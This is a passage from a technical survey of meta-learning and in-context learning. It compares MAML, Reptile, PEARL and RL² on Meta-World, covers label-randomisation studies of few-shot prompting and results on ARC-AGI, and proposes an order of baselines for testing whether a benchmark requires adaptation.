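They also checked PEARL in two ways. First, they trained it to push buttons of ten colours, and it succeeded with five new colours. This shows that their version of PEARL worked, but it is weak evidence that the context helped, since every method could push the new buttons without adapting. Second, they fine-tuned PEARL's weights on three unseen Atari games, and it did about as well as the fine-tuned multi-task and Reptile agents. PEARL's flat results on those games were therefore due to its frozen weights, not worse pretraining, although on Atari even an agent with no pretraining would have come close.

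The comparison is a fair test of PEARL in its published form. A frozen policy that chooses among behaviours it has already learned is unlikely to master a new game, however long it plays. But the comparison is not a fair test of training methods, because only one agent could change its weights for 100,000 steps. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in image classification by pairing every trained network with every adaptation method.

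Reptile is the cleaner comparison because it and the multi-task agent fine-tune their weights in the same way. Training Reptile for adaptation gave it no consistent advantage on any of the three benchmarks. This is good evidence against Reptile in these settings, but other methods could still help. The study did not include MAML, whose outer loop differentiates through the adaptation step.

### Meta-World: one arm and fifty jobs

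*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) has 50 tasks for the same simulated arm at the same table, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg. Yu and colleagues thought that Atari games have too little in common for an agent to transfer skills between them, and that locomotion tasks differ too little to require new skills, so they wanted a benchmark in between.

Each job is a family of tasks in which the positions of the objects and targets vary. This variation is meant to discourage memorisation. If the door always stood in one place and the drawer in another, an agent could identify the job from an object's position alone. Varying the positions can also make different jobs, such as closing a drawer and pushing a block, require nearly the same movement.

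The benchmark has three tests for meta-learning:

- ML1 uses a single family, with 50 sets of positions for training and 50 others for testing. The agent isn't told where the goal is, so it has to find out by trial and error. This tests only variations.
- ML10 uses ten families for training and five unseen families for testing.
- ML45 uses 45 families for training and five unseen families for testing.

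In ML10 and ML45, the agent isn't told which family it faces. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training families that resemble the test families. These are the percentage success rates from the updated version of their paper.

| Method | ML10, training families | ML10, unseen families | ML45, training families | ML45, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
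| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

RL² learned the training families far better than MAML did, but it did little or no better on unseen ones. The reported figures are averages of each method's highest success rate during training, so they probably overstate how well a single finished agent would do. The difference between training and unseen families is also hard to interpret. PEARL did better on the unseen families of ML45 than on the training families, perhaps because the five unseen ones are easier.

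ML10 has only five unseen task families, so each accounts for 20 points of the score. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025) trained MAML on eight families and reported a success rate of 21.0% on training families and 13.2% on the five unseen ones. Results on the unseen families were uneven. The agent closed a door in 42% of attempts, swept an object into a hole in 20%, and opened a drawer in 4%, but never pulled the lever or placed the object on the shelf.

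The MAML-trained network got its two best results on opening a door and sweeping, which were similar to tasks it had trained on. This looks more like transfer of familiar movements than a general ability to learn new tasks. The evidence is limited because the study was small, used short episodes of 150 steps, and compared MAML only with an untrained network. Ordinary multi-task training might have produced the same transfer.

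The ranking of methods also changes from family to family. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranked seven methods on each unseen family of ML10 throughout training. MAML had the best average rank, although it is the oldest method apart from RL². RL² ranked first at opening drawers and joint last at sweeping. On the shelf task, five of the seven methods had the same average rank, most likely because none of them ever succeeded.

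### What Meta-World+ changed

Some published comparisons on Meta-World were wrong because researchers treated scores from two versions of the benchmark as equivalent. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) explains that new reward functions had replaced the original ones without clear documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the original reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one ranges from 0 to 10.

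The effect was large on MT10, a multi-task test in which the agent is told which of ten tasks to do and is scored on the same tasks it trained on. The table shows percentage success rates for three multi-task methods.

| Method | Published comparison | Rerun with old rewards | Rerun with new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

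Soft Modularization was slightly ahead when all three methods used the new rewards. In the published comparison, it was 17 points behind MOORE, but its score came from the old rewards while the other two methods' scores came from the new ones.

Among meta-learning methods, MAML did equally well with either set of rewards, while RL² did much worse with the old ones. RL² receives each reward as an input to its network, and McLean and colleagues think the very large values of the old rewards made it hard to train. With the new rewards, they found no statistical difference between RL² and MAML. The weak results for RL² in the first version of the Meta-World paper may thus have been due more to the size of the rewards than to its ability to adapt.

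Meta-World+ keeps both sets of rewards and lets researchers choose between them, so they can reproduce old results and state which version they used. It also adds ML25, a medium-sized test with 25 training families, and lets researchers assemble their own task sets. In McLean and colleagues' experiments, an agent has ten episodes to adapt to an unseen task before scoring begins.

The paper describes the overall performance of MAML and RL² as modest. MAML's success on unseen task families was about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 families. More variety should help an agent learn how to learn, so either 45 families are still too few or MAML can't use the added variety.

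### The difficulty of training on many tasks at once

In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby and colleagues support the first explanation. They argue that learning to adapt to entirely new tasks from only 45 training tasks is unrealistic without further assumptions. They think ML45 mainly tests whether one network can learn 45 tasks together.

Identifying the task should be the easy part, since one look at the objects on the table may be enough. Finding a hidden goal is harder. The greatest difficulty, in their view, is what they call the multi-task barrier, where training on several tasks at once can cause more interference than useful sharing of knowledge. In the original Meta-World study, the best multi-task agent succeeded only 38.5% of the time across all 50 tasks, even though it was told which task to do and the positions were fixed. The barrier isn't absolute, since RL² reached 70% on the training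 families of ML45.

Part of the problem is that rewards differ in scale between tasks. A value function trained to minimise squared error gives most weight to tasks with large returns. If its estimates are off by 10% on two tasks whose correct values are 1,000 and 10, the errors add 10,000 and 1 to the loss. Meta-World's newer rewards all have the same maximum, but the agent learns some tasks sooner than others, so the tasks' values still differ widely during training.

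AMAGO-2 removes this dependence in two steps. It divides the possible values into bins and trains the value function to pick the right ones, so the loss no longer grows with the size of the return. It then trains the policy on the agent's past actions with the loss

$$L_t=-\mathbf 1\{A(h_t,a_t)>0\}\,\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ summarises the agent's experience so far, and $A$ is how much better the value function rates action $a_t$ than the policy's average action. The policy imitates any action with a positive $A$ and ignores the others. An action that is slightly better than average counts as much as one that is far better, so tasks with large rewards no longer dominate.

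On the training families of ML45, this agent had more than twice the success rate of the original RL² agent after the same 100 million steps. Its success rate was still 1.4 times that of RL² after 400 million. It received no task labels and inferred each task from its own experience.

To check that reward scale was the cause, Grigsby and colleagues trained agents on five Procgen games, then trained new agents with Coinrun's rewards multiplied by 100 and another game's rewards divided by 10. Agents with the usual losses still learned Coinrun but failed to improve on the other four games. The new method was much less affected.

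Better multi-task training can raise ML45 scores without improving how well agents adapt to new tasks. A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have failed to learn the training task families and so have few skills to transfer.

### Recent scores on unseen families

Najar and colleagues report that METTA succeeds more than half the time on the unseen task families of both ML10 and ML45, well above the 35.8% and 39.9% of the best methods in the original study. However, METTA received the goal's coordinates, which Meta-World hides in meta-learning tests, according to McLean and colleagues. METTA therefore had to infer only the type of task and how to do it, not the target's location.

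Its lead over other methods in the same experiments is better evidence, because all the methods were given the goal. On unseen families, the lead was up to 40 points.

METTA stores a summary at the end of each episode and can use it in later ones. Versions without these summaries learned ML10's training families almost as well as the full system, but stayed at about 30% on the unseen families. Experience from earlier episodes therefore seems to help METTA especially on unfamiliar tasks.

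It is less clear whether METTA learns new skills from this experience. Its internal summaries of unseen tasks lie close to those of related training tasks, which is consistent with it recognising a similar task and reusing the movements. When Najar and colleagues replaced METTA's memory with an ordinary recurrent network, the agent still learned the training families but did much worse on unseen ones.

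Agents that learn from demonstrations also do worse on new tasks. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) fine-tunes a meta-trained policy on a few examples of each new task. The policy succeeded on 87.2% of attempts at ML10's training tasks and 56.8% at its new ones. For ML45, the rates were 79.1% and 37.5%, and on new RLBench tasks the rate was only 10.8%. These scores are not comparable with METTA's, because an agent can see what to do from demonstrations but can only learn how well it is doing from rewards.

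Papers that report results on ML10 don't always use the same test. *MATE* (2026) uses the name for a different list of ten tasks and gives the agent one of them at random in each episode. Its list includes sweeping an object into a hole, which the standard ML10 holds out for testing. Episode lengths also vary, from 150 steps in Atamuradov's study to 300 in *MATE* and 500 in METTA's experiments.

### Improvement over successive attempts

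A high score on an unseen task may come from skills the agent already had, so measuring whether the agent improves with experience on the task is more informative.

On Meta-World, MetaBFM, the method from *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, improved over repeated episodes only on task families it had seen in training. The experiment tested its component for inferring the task from rewards, which was trained with two episodes per task. On the 45 training families of ML45, it could keep improving for 25 episodes if enough random noise was added to its guess about the task. With little noise, it settled on an early guess and soon stopped improving. More noise made its second episode worse but let it find better behaviours later. On the five unseen families, its success stayed near zero at every noise level, which suggests that none of the behaviours available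 to it could solve those tasks.

Gradient steps do not guarantee steady improvement either. Atamuradov trained MAML to adapt in one step, then tested it with one to three steps on unseen Meta-World tasks. The first step raised the reward for opening a drawer and placing an object on a shelf, but further steps added little or lowered it. The reward for closing a door kept rising. The agent never succeeded at the shelf task, despite the higher reward.

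In the *AMAGO-2* experiments, the benefit of a second attempt depended on what agents could learn from the first. After training on all 16 Procgen games, the agent did better on its second try at an unseen level, especially in versions that show only part of the level at a time. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds, agents received a written description of each task and had two attempts at the same layout. The second attempt helped on only a few of the 68 kinds of task, even though the agents could see only part of the grid.

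## Whether language models learn from the examples in a prompt

The BabyAI agents read a description of each task and could learn more only by attempting it. A language model often gets a few worked examples along with a description. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt for finding names in text. Two sentences come with answers, which mark "Apple" as an organisation and "iPhone 15" as a product. The third has no answer, and the model supplies one by continuing the text. This is few-shot prompting, and researchers call the model's use of the examples in-context learning.

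The worked examples in the prompt are the support set, and the last sentence is the query. The model's weights stay fixed, so the examples affect the answer only through its context, the text it receives as input. Similarly, a recurrent policy with a record of its past rewards can use them to choose actions while its weights stay fixed.

The 2020 paper that introduced the language model GPT-3 reported that accuracy grew faster with model size when the prompt contained examples than when it didn't. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) quotes that paper's conclusion that larger models are better at in-context learning. But a less impressive explanation is that a model trained on millions of reviews may already be able to tell positive ones from negative ones, and the examples may only indicate that this is the task.

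### Replacing the labels with random ones

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learn from the labels in a prompt's examples. They compared prompts with no examples, with 16 correctly labelled examples, and with 16 examples whose labels they drew at random from the task's possible labels. If a model learns from the examples which inputs go with which labels, it should lose most of its advantage over the prompt with no examples when the labels are random.

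They used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, the largest being GPT-3. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice questions, although the two largest models ran on only six of them. Each model answered in two ways. With $k$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a query $x$, the direct method picks the most probable label, and the channel method picks the label that makes the query most probable:

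$$\text{direct:}\ \arg\max_y P(y\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k,x)\qquad \text{channel:}\ \arg\max_y P(x\mid y_1,x_1,\dots,y_k,x_k,y)$$

Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average fall was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Labels that were always wrong also did surprisingly little harm. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from the examples on multiple-choice tasks. In classification it lost nearly ten points but still did better than with no examples.

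To find out what the examples do contribute, Min and colleagues started from the randomly labelled prompts and made further changes.

| Further change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences replace the inputs | Falls by 3 to 16 points in most cases |
| Random English words replace the labels, direct method | Falls by 5 to 16 points |
| Random English words replace the labels, channel method | Falls by 0 to 2 points |
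| Only the inputs or only the labels remain | About as low as with no examples, or lower |

The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

One of the six models, MetaICL, is a version of GPT-2 further meta-trained on many datasets to answer from examples in the prompt. Its performance fell by only 0.1 to 0.9 points when the labels were random. Min and colleagues suggest that meta-training encouraged the model to rely on simple cues such as the format. The work on memorisation may explain why. If "positive" means the same thing in every training task, the tasks aren't mutually exclusive, and a model can do well without using the pairing of inputs and labels in the examples.

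Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. If learning a task means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the examples, Min and colleagues conclude that these models did not learn new tasks at test time. The models did learn under a broader definition that includes adjusting to a format and a set of answers. The paper also points out a testable consequence of the strict definition, that in-context learning may fail on any task whose input-label link the model had not already learned in pretraining.

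### Datasets on which correct labels matter

Kang Min Yoo and colleagues objected in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) that averages over many datasets hid large differences between them. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J was as much as 80 points more accurate with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones.

They measured the effect on 17 classification datasets by varying the percentage $s$ of correctly labelled examples and fitting a line to the accuracy $y$:

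$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$, called the sensitivity, averaged 0.309 in the paper's own setup, so changing all the labels from correct to wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Across individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

A second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER), compares the benefit of correct labels with the whole benefit of the examples:

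$$\text{GLER}=\frac{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 50% without examples, 70% with random labels and 80% with correct labels. Its GLER is 10/30, so a third of the benefit comes from the labels being correct and the rest comes from other aspects of the examples.

The disagreement with Min and colleagues comes partly from differences in method. Yoo and colleagues found that models were less sensitive to wrong labels when they used the channel method or when their bias towards certain answers was corrected. The choice of datasets also matters. Where sensitivity was below 0.1, the models could hardly do the task even with correct labels. If a model doesn't benefit from the examples, wrong labels can't lower its score much, so a small drop is good evidence of prior knowledge only if the model scores well with correct labels. Min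 and colleagues acknowledge that several of their models were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets when using the direct method.

### Flipped and invented labels

In a task with two classes, about half of all random labels are correct, and together they provide no information about the rule. Flipped labels, which mark every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", provide as much information as the correct ones. A model that follows flipped labels will give the opposite of the usual answers, so its accuracy measured against those answers will fall below 50%.

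In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. GPT-3's accuracy against the original labels fell only to about chance, so it lost its usual answers without adopting the flipped ones. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the flipped examples most of the time. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%.

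Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger. Their evidence for the effect of size alone is weaker than this suggests, since they class even the largest GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaves like one. Training also affects this ability. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, never did much worse than guessing when all the labels were flipped. Instruction training does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, which belongs to a family of instruction-trained models, did do much worse than guessing.

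The same study also replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". Unlike flipped labels, these invented labels don't contradict what the model has already learned, but they no longer reveal the task. Small models lost much more accuracy from this change than large ones. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but scored well above chance with 540 billion. Code-davinci-002, the strongest of OpenAI's Codex models, scored above 80%, while the weaker ones were near chance. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM with invented labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size, so instruction training helped models learn new labels, though it also made them less likely to follow examples that contradicted the usual meaning of familiar ones.

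Models do not always have to learn much to use invented labels. Film reviews divide so naturally into good and bad that a model may need the examples only to find out which group is called "foo", which is a single bit of information. The matching step of Centroid Networks does something similar. Even small models beat guessing on film reviews with few examples, which fits this explanation.

### An example that recognition can't solve

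A harder case needs a rule that the model wouldn't guess from the look of the task. Suppose a prompt contains these messages to a shop:

| Message | Label |
|---|---|
| The kettle came on Monday and works well. | foo |
| The lamp came on Friday and is broken. | bar |
| The toaster came on Monday and is broken. | foo |

The query is "The radio came on Friday and works well."

The messages look like customer feedback, so a model that only recognises familiar tasks will sort them by whether the customer is happy. The first two examples seem to confirm this rule, since they label working products "foo" and broken ones "bar". The model would therefore label the radio "foo".

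Now suppose the model considers two rules, one based on the product's condition and one on the day of delivery. Each rule can assign the labels in two ways, which makes four hypotheses. The first message leaves two of them: either working products are "foo" or Monday deliveries are. The second message fits both, so it rules out neither. The third rules out the product's condition, since the toaster is broken and still "foo". That leaves the day of delivery, so the radio is "bar".

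The model can get the two bits it needs only from how the examples pair labels with messages, so without examples it can only guess. If randomizing the labels changed the toaster's label to "bar", the examples would support the wrong rule. Random labels should therefore hurt performance badly on this task, though they may barely affect it on ordinary sentiment analysis.

The model still uses its existing knowledge to recognize weekdays, but it can't have learned from pretraining that weekdays decide the label here.

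### Two abilities in one score

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named two abilities, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, a model identifies a known task from the examples, even without correct labels, and applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it learns a link between inputs and labels that pretraining did not contain. An ordinary few-shot score reflects both abilities without separating them.

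"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" (Pan et al., 2023) separates task recognition, in which a model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. The paper reports controlled experiments on a range of classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. Recognition alone gave scores well above guessing, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples. This accounts for much of the earlier disagreement over whether models learn from the examples in a prompt. Small models on familiar tasks rely on recognition, so random labels hardly change their scores, while larger models can do both.

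Adding more examples provides a practical check. If accuracy levels off after a few, the model has probably used them only to identify the task. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples, but Wei and colleagues found that, with invented labels, large models gained more from additional examples than small models did.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both abilities through pretraining and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model did at in-context learning overall. Their combination of two small models outperformed a model with more than twice as many weights. In Kapl and colleagues' small transformers, recall from the weights similarly displaced the use of labels in the sequence, though gradually.

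Accuracy can also miss part of what a model learns from its examples. If random labels lower its confidence in the right answer from 90% to 60%, its accuracy doesn't change. Jannik Kossen and colleagues therefore also measured the probabilities in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023). They gave LLaMA and Falcon models as many examples as would fit in the prompt and compared the usual labels with flipped ones over 100 runs. The models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. A learner with no prior knowledge would find both versions of a task equally easy, because only the label names differ. The models' prior knowledge therefore still influenced their answers, even when the prompt was full of examples that contradicted it.

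### Whether examples still help

The models in these studies are now obsolete. Newer models often do about as well on standard benchmarks with an instruction alone as they do with examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested newer models on GSM8K and MATH, two collections of maths problems, with and without worked solutions in the prompt. Solutions written by the strong models Qwen-max and DeepSeek-R1 generally worked better than the usual set of eight examples. In some cases they also beat the prompt without examples, but overall they improved on it little or not at all.

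The effect of examples varies by model. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five models with different numbers of examples. Two Llama models did best with none, and GPT-4o-mini did best with eight. Gemini Flash Lite scored 0.886 without examples and 0.922 with two, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With three, five or eight examples, it scored between 0.898 and 0.917. This early peak would be expected if the examples mostly clarify the task, though the study suggests that the uneven quality of randomly drawn examples also contributed.

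Examples seem more useful on specialised tasks. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) used language models to predict how people will travel, such as by car or on foot, and reports considerable gains from examples in most cases. It compared the best score from prompts with one to ten examples against a single score without examples. This favours the examples, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Even so, some models did no better with examples. The paper suggests that highly capable reasoning models may already have enough knowledge of the subject.

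Examples may also matter less because instructions now provide some of the information that examples used to provide. In 2022, the examples showed a model which answers were possible. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the instruction for one dataset is to answer only "True" or "False". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still calls few-shot prompting one of the most effective strategies, and lists unfamiliar formats and specialised labelling schemes among the cases where an instruction alone fails.

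Longer contexts also allow far more examples. The cross-domain study puts 100, 200 or 300 in a prompt, as many as in a small training set. If Pan, Gao and colleagues are right, prompts this long should help most when the rule is new to the model. If neither two nor 300 examples change the few-shot score on a benchmark, that score measures what the model could already do without them.

### Puzzles whose rule appears only in the examples

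Solvers need the examples in ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, followed by a new input for which the solver must produce the exact output. No instruction states the rule, which changes from task to task. In a made-up task of this kind, every input has some hollow shapes and one coloured cell in a corner, and every output shows the shapes filled with that colour.

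Knowing the possible answers doesn't help when the answer is a grid. A 10 × 10 grid with ten colours can be filled in $10^{100}$ ways, so random guessing scores almost 0%, compared with 50% in sentiment analysis with two labels.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the competition rules for ARC-AGI-2. The benchmark has 1,000 training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 hidden tasks. A solver gets two attempts at each test input and must finish within 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access.

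*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score on the private tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same figure for the winner, Yi-Chia Chen. Three other teams passed 85%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, in which a group of agents, all running on the same language model, write and test programs that turn inputs into outputs. Another agent then inspects the results and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Because the agents can check a program against each example pair, a wrong output in an example could lead them to throw away the right program, whereas wrong labels often made little difference in the sentiment tasks of 2022.

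The tasks must be new as well as unexplained, because a model that saw a puzzle's answer during training doesn't need the examples. According to The Decoder, the company Poetiq found that many language models do significantly worse on ARC's semi-private tasks than on its public ones. The likely cause is that public puzzles end up in training data. Scores on hidden tasks are therefore better evidence of learning from the examples.

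### Changing the weights for each puzzle

Some ARC solvers also train on the examples, which is called test-time training. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) applied a standard version of it to ARC-AGI-1, the easier first version:

1. Take the example pairs of one puzzle and make altered copies of them, to get more training data.
2. Train a fresh set of LoRA weights on these pairs.
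3. Use the adapted model to predict the output for the puzzle's test input, which it has not trained on.

Updating the weights on each puzzle's examples resembles the inner loop of MAML, without an outer loop to prepare the model for it. Accuracy rose with the amount of training per puzzle. When the outputs in the examples were wrong, the gain disappeared and accuracy was 2%. This test applies random labels to weight updates, and its result is the opposite of what Min and colleagues found with prompts. The improvement must have come from the rule in the examples, since training for the same time on grids of the same format didn't help.

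Other solvers use no pretraining. CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle to find a short description of its grids. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, puts CompressARC's score at about 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. A network can therefore learn some of the rules from a few example pairs, helped only by its architecture.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on the training puzzles together with the example pairs of the test puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde points out that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. A solver can therefore reuse concepts, as an image classifier reuses features, but it still has to work out which concepts a puzzle combines and how. Faisal reports that a more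 recent model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is far below the best systems' scores but higher than the winning private score of 2025.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example pairs with games. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

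In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two ways of running the same model. In the standard setup, only the notes the model saves carry over from one move to the next. The other setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. The table also includes the percentages Faisal reports for three newer entries.

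| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not reported |

The adapter changes what the model remembers, so the gap reflects memory. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same effect within one game. At the time, no leading model on the official leaderboard could get past the first of the game's six levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

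GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that it wrote out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. This is learning in the strict sense that Min and colleagues found missing in 2022, because the model's weights do not contain the rules of a hidden game. The model still relied on abilities from its earlier training, including the ability to explore, reason and plan.

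Frieder's agents make the process easier to follow. They try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then write the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable code to files they can still read when the context fills up. They scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

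## Testing whether a benchmark needs adaptation and comparing methods fairly

An agent that works out a hidden game and keeps notes on it needs data from that game but doesn't need to update its weights. Researchers separate these needs by withholding one thing at a time and measuring how much of the score remains. The table lists the main cases, with scores given as accuracies or success rates in percent. The share kept is the part of the above-chance score that remains after something is withheld.

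| Test | Withheld | Score with it | Score without it | Share kept | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML on 5-shot miniImageNet (Raghu and colleagues) | Weight changes in the body | 63.1 | 61.0 | 0.95 | The features hardly need to change |
| MAML against NIL on the same tasks (Raghu and colleagues) | All weight changes | 63.1 | 62.2 | 0.98 | No weight changes needed |
| Simulated locomotion (Fakoor and colleagues) | All weight changes | Higher in some task families | On a par with PEARL | – | No weight changes needed for a good score |
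| MAML against an ordinary classifier on miniImageNet (Miranda and colleagues) | Training for adaptation | 62.4 | 60.1 | 0.95 | Little or no need for meta-training |
| Reptile against multi-task training on new robot tasks (Mandi and colleagues) | Training for adaptation | About equal | About equal | – | No need for meta-training |
| Omniglot, 5-way (Huang and colleagues) | Support labels | 99.7 | 99.1 | 0.99 | Labels needed only to number the classes |
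| miniImageNet (Huang and colleagues) | Support labels | 80.5 | 69.9 | 0.82 | Labels help somewhat |
| Birds, after training on miniImageNet (Huang and colleagues) | Support labels | 61.4 | 44.6 | 0.59 | Labels help a lot |
| GPT-J on multiple-choice questions (Min and colleagues) | Correct labels | – | – | 0.97 | Correct labels hardly needed |
| Counting objects in FSC-147 (Hobley and Prisacariu) | Example boxes | – | Competitive | – | The photograph gives the task away |
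| LIBERO Object (Lian and colleagues) | Instructions | 98.8 | 99.6 | 1.01 | The scene gives the task away |
| LIBERO Goal (Lian and colleagues) | Instructions | 97.4 | 9.8 | 0.10 | Task data needed |
| Invented grammars (Willkomm and colleagues) | Examples | 95 | 6 | 0.06 | Task data needed |
| Simulated locomotion (Fakoor and colleagues) | Memory of past rewards | On a par with PEARL | Fails to learn | – | Task data needed |

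The locomotion tasks appear twice because they require data from the new task but no weight changes.

### How to calculate the share and when to distrust it

With $c$ for the score from guessing, the share kept is

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{without}}-c}{s_{\text{with}}-c}$$

None of the studies reports this ratio, but it can be calculated from their published scores. In a 5-way task, guessing scores 20%. On miniImageNet, Huang and colleagues' network scored 60.5 points above that with labels and 49.9 points above it without them, a ratio of 0.82. The same calculation gives 79.1/79.7, or 0.99, for Omniglot and 24.6/41.4, or 0.59, for the birds. Dividing the raw scores instead would give a system that guesses a ratio of about 0.25 on miniImageNet. For the robots and the grammars, guessing scores close to zero. The GPT-J figure is the share of the gain over a prompt with no examples, not over guessing.

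The ratio depends on the network as well as the benchmark. With a four-layer network, Huang and colleagues' scores give a ratio of 0.73 on miniImageNet and 0.64 on the bird benchmark. The larger network in the table raises the first figure to 0.82 and lowers the second to 0.59. Someone who tested only the small network would see a much smaller difference between the two benchmarks.

When both accuracies are close to 100%, their ratio stays near 1 even if the error rate changes a lot. On Omniglot the ratio is 0.99, although the error rate tripled from 0.3% to 0.9%.

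A low ratio may only mean that the baseline was poor. On miniImageNet, for example, Huang and colleagues' ordinary clustering kept much less of the score than their improved version did. A weak system in the denominator makes the ratio too high. Ratios from separate experiments also can't be combined. Methods still do well on MAML's tasks without weight changes, and also without meta-training, but neither result shows what happens when both are missing.

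### Which baselines to run, and in what order

It makes sense to start with the baseline that receives the least information, because if it does well, a high score from any other system says little about adaptation. For a new classification benchmark, the order could be:

1. **Query only.** Train a network that never sees the support set. If the system has an inner loop, also record its accuracy before adaptation. A high score means that the test input gives the task away, and the benchmark needs repair before anyone compares methods on it.
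2. **Support inputs without labels.** Cluster the support images, or give a language model examples with random labels. If most of the score survives, the system already knows what counts as a class, or already knows the task.
3. **Labels, but fixed features.** Use class averages or a logistic regression on a frozen body. A high score means that the task needs labelled examples but no new features.
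4. **Ordinary training.** Train the same network on the same data without small tasks, then adapt it in several ways, including fine-tuning all its weights. If it matches the meta-learned network, the benchmark gives no reason to prefer meta-training.
5. **The support set alone.** Train a new network on each task from random weights. The gap between this score and the others is what earlier training of any kind contributed.

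If a baseline succeeds without some component, the benchmark doesn't require that component. Failure is much weaker evidence that the component is needed, since someone may build a better baseline, as happened after Raghu and colleagues got only 39.7% from an ordinary classifier. The claim that a benchmark requires adaptation is therefore always provisional, though it becomes more convincing when people who want to disprove it have tried several strong baselines and failed.

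The fourth step also needs several adaptation methods, because a network with good features can still do badly with a method that doesn't suit it, as Miranda and colleagues' classifier did with MAML's inner steps.

### A benchmark with several kinds of visual task

Bohdal, Tian and colleagues designed *Meta Omnium* so that one set of features would be less likely to suit every task. For example, recognising an object is easier with features that ignore rotation, while outlining it may require features that rotate with the picture. The benchmark covers 21 datasets with about 160,000 images. Systems train on classifying images, outlining objects and locating body parts. A fourth kind of task, which includes predicting an object's angle, appears only in testing.

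Each of the three training tasks has two tests, one with new classes from familiar datasets and one with unfamiliar datasets. The table gives scores on both tests for systems trained on one kind of task at a time, with one to five examples per class. Classification scores are accuracies, outlining scores measure overlap with the correct outline, and body-part scores are the percentage of points placed close enough to the correct position.

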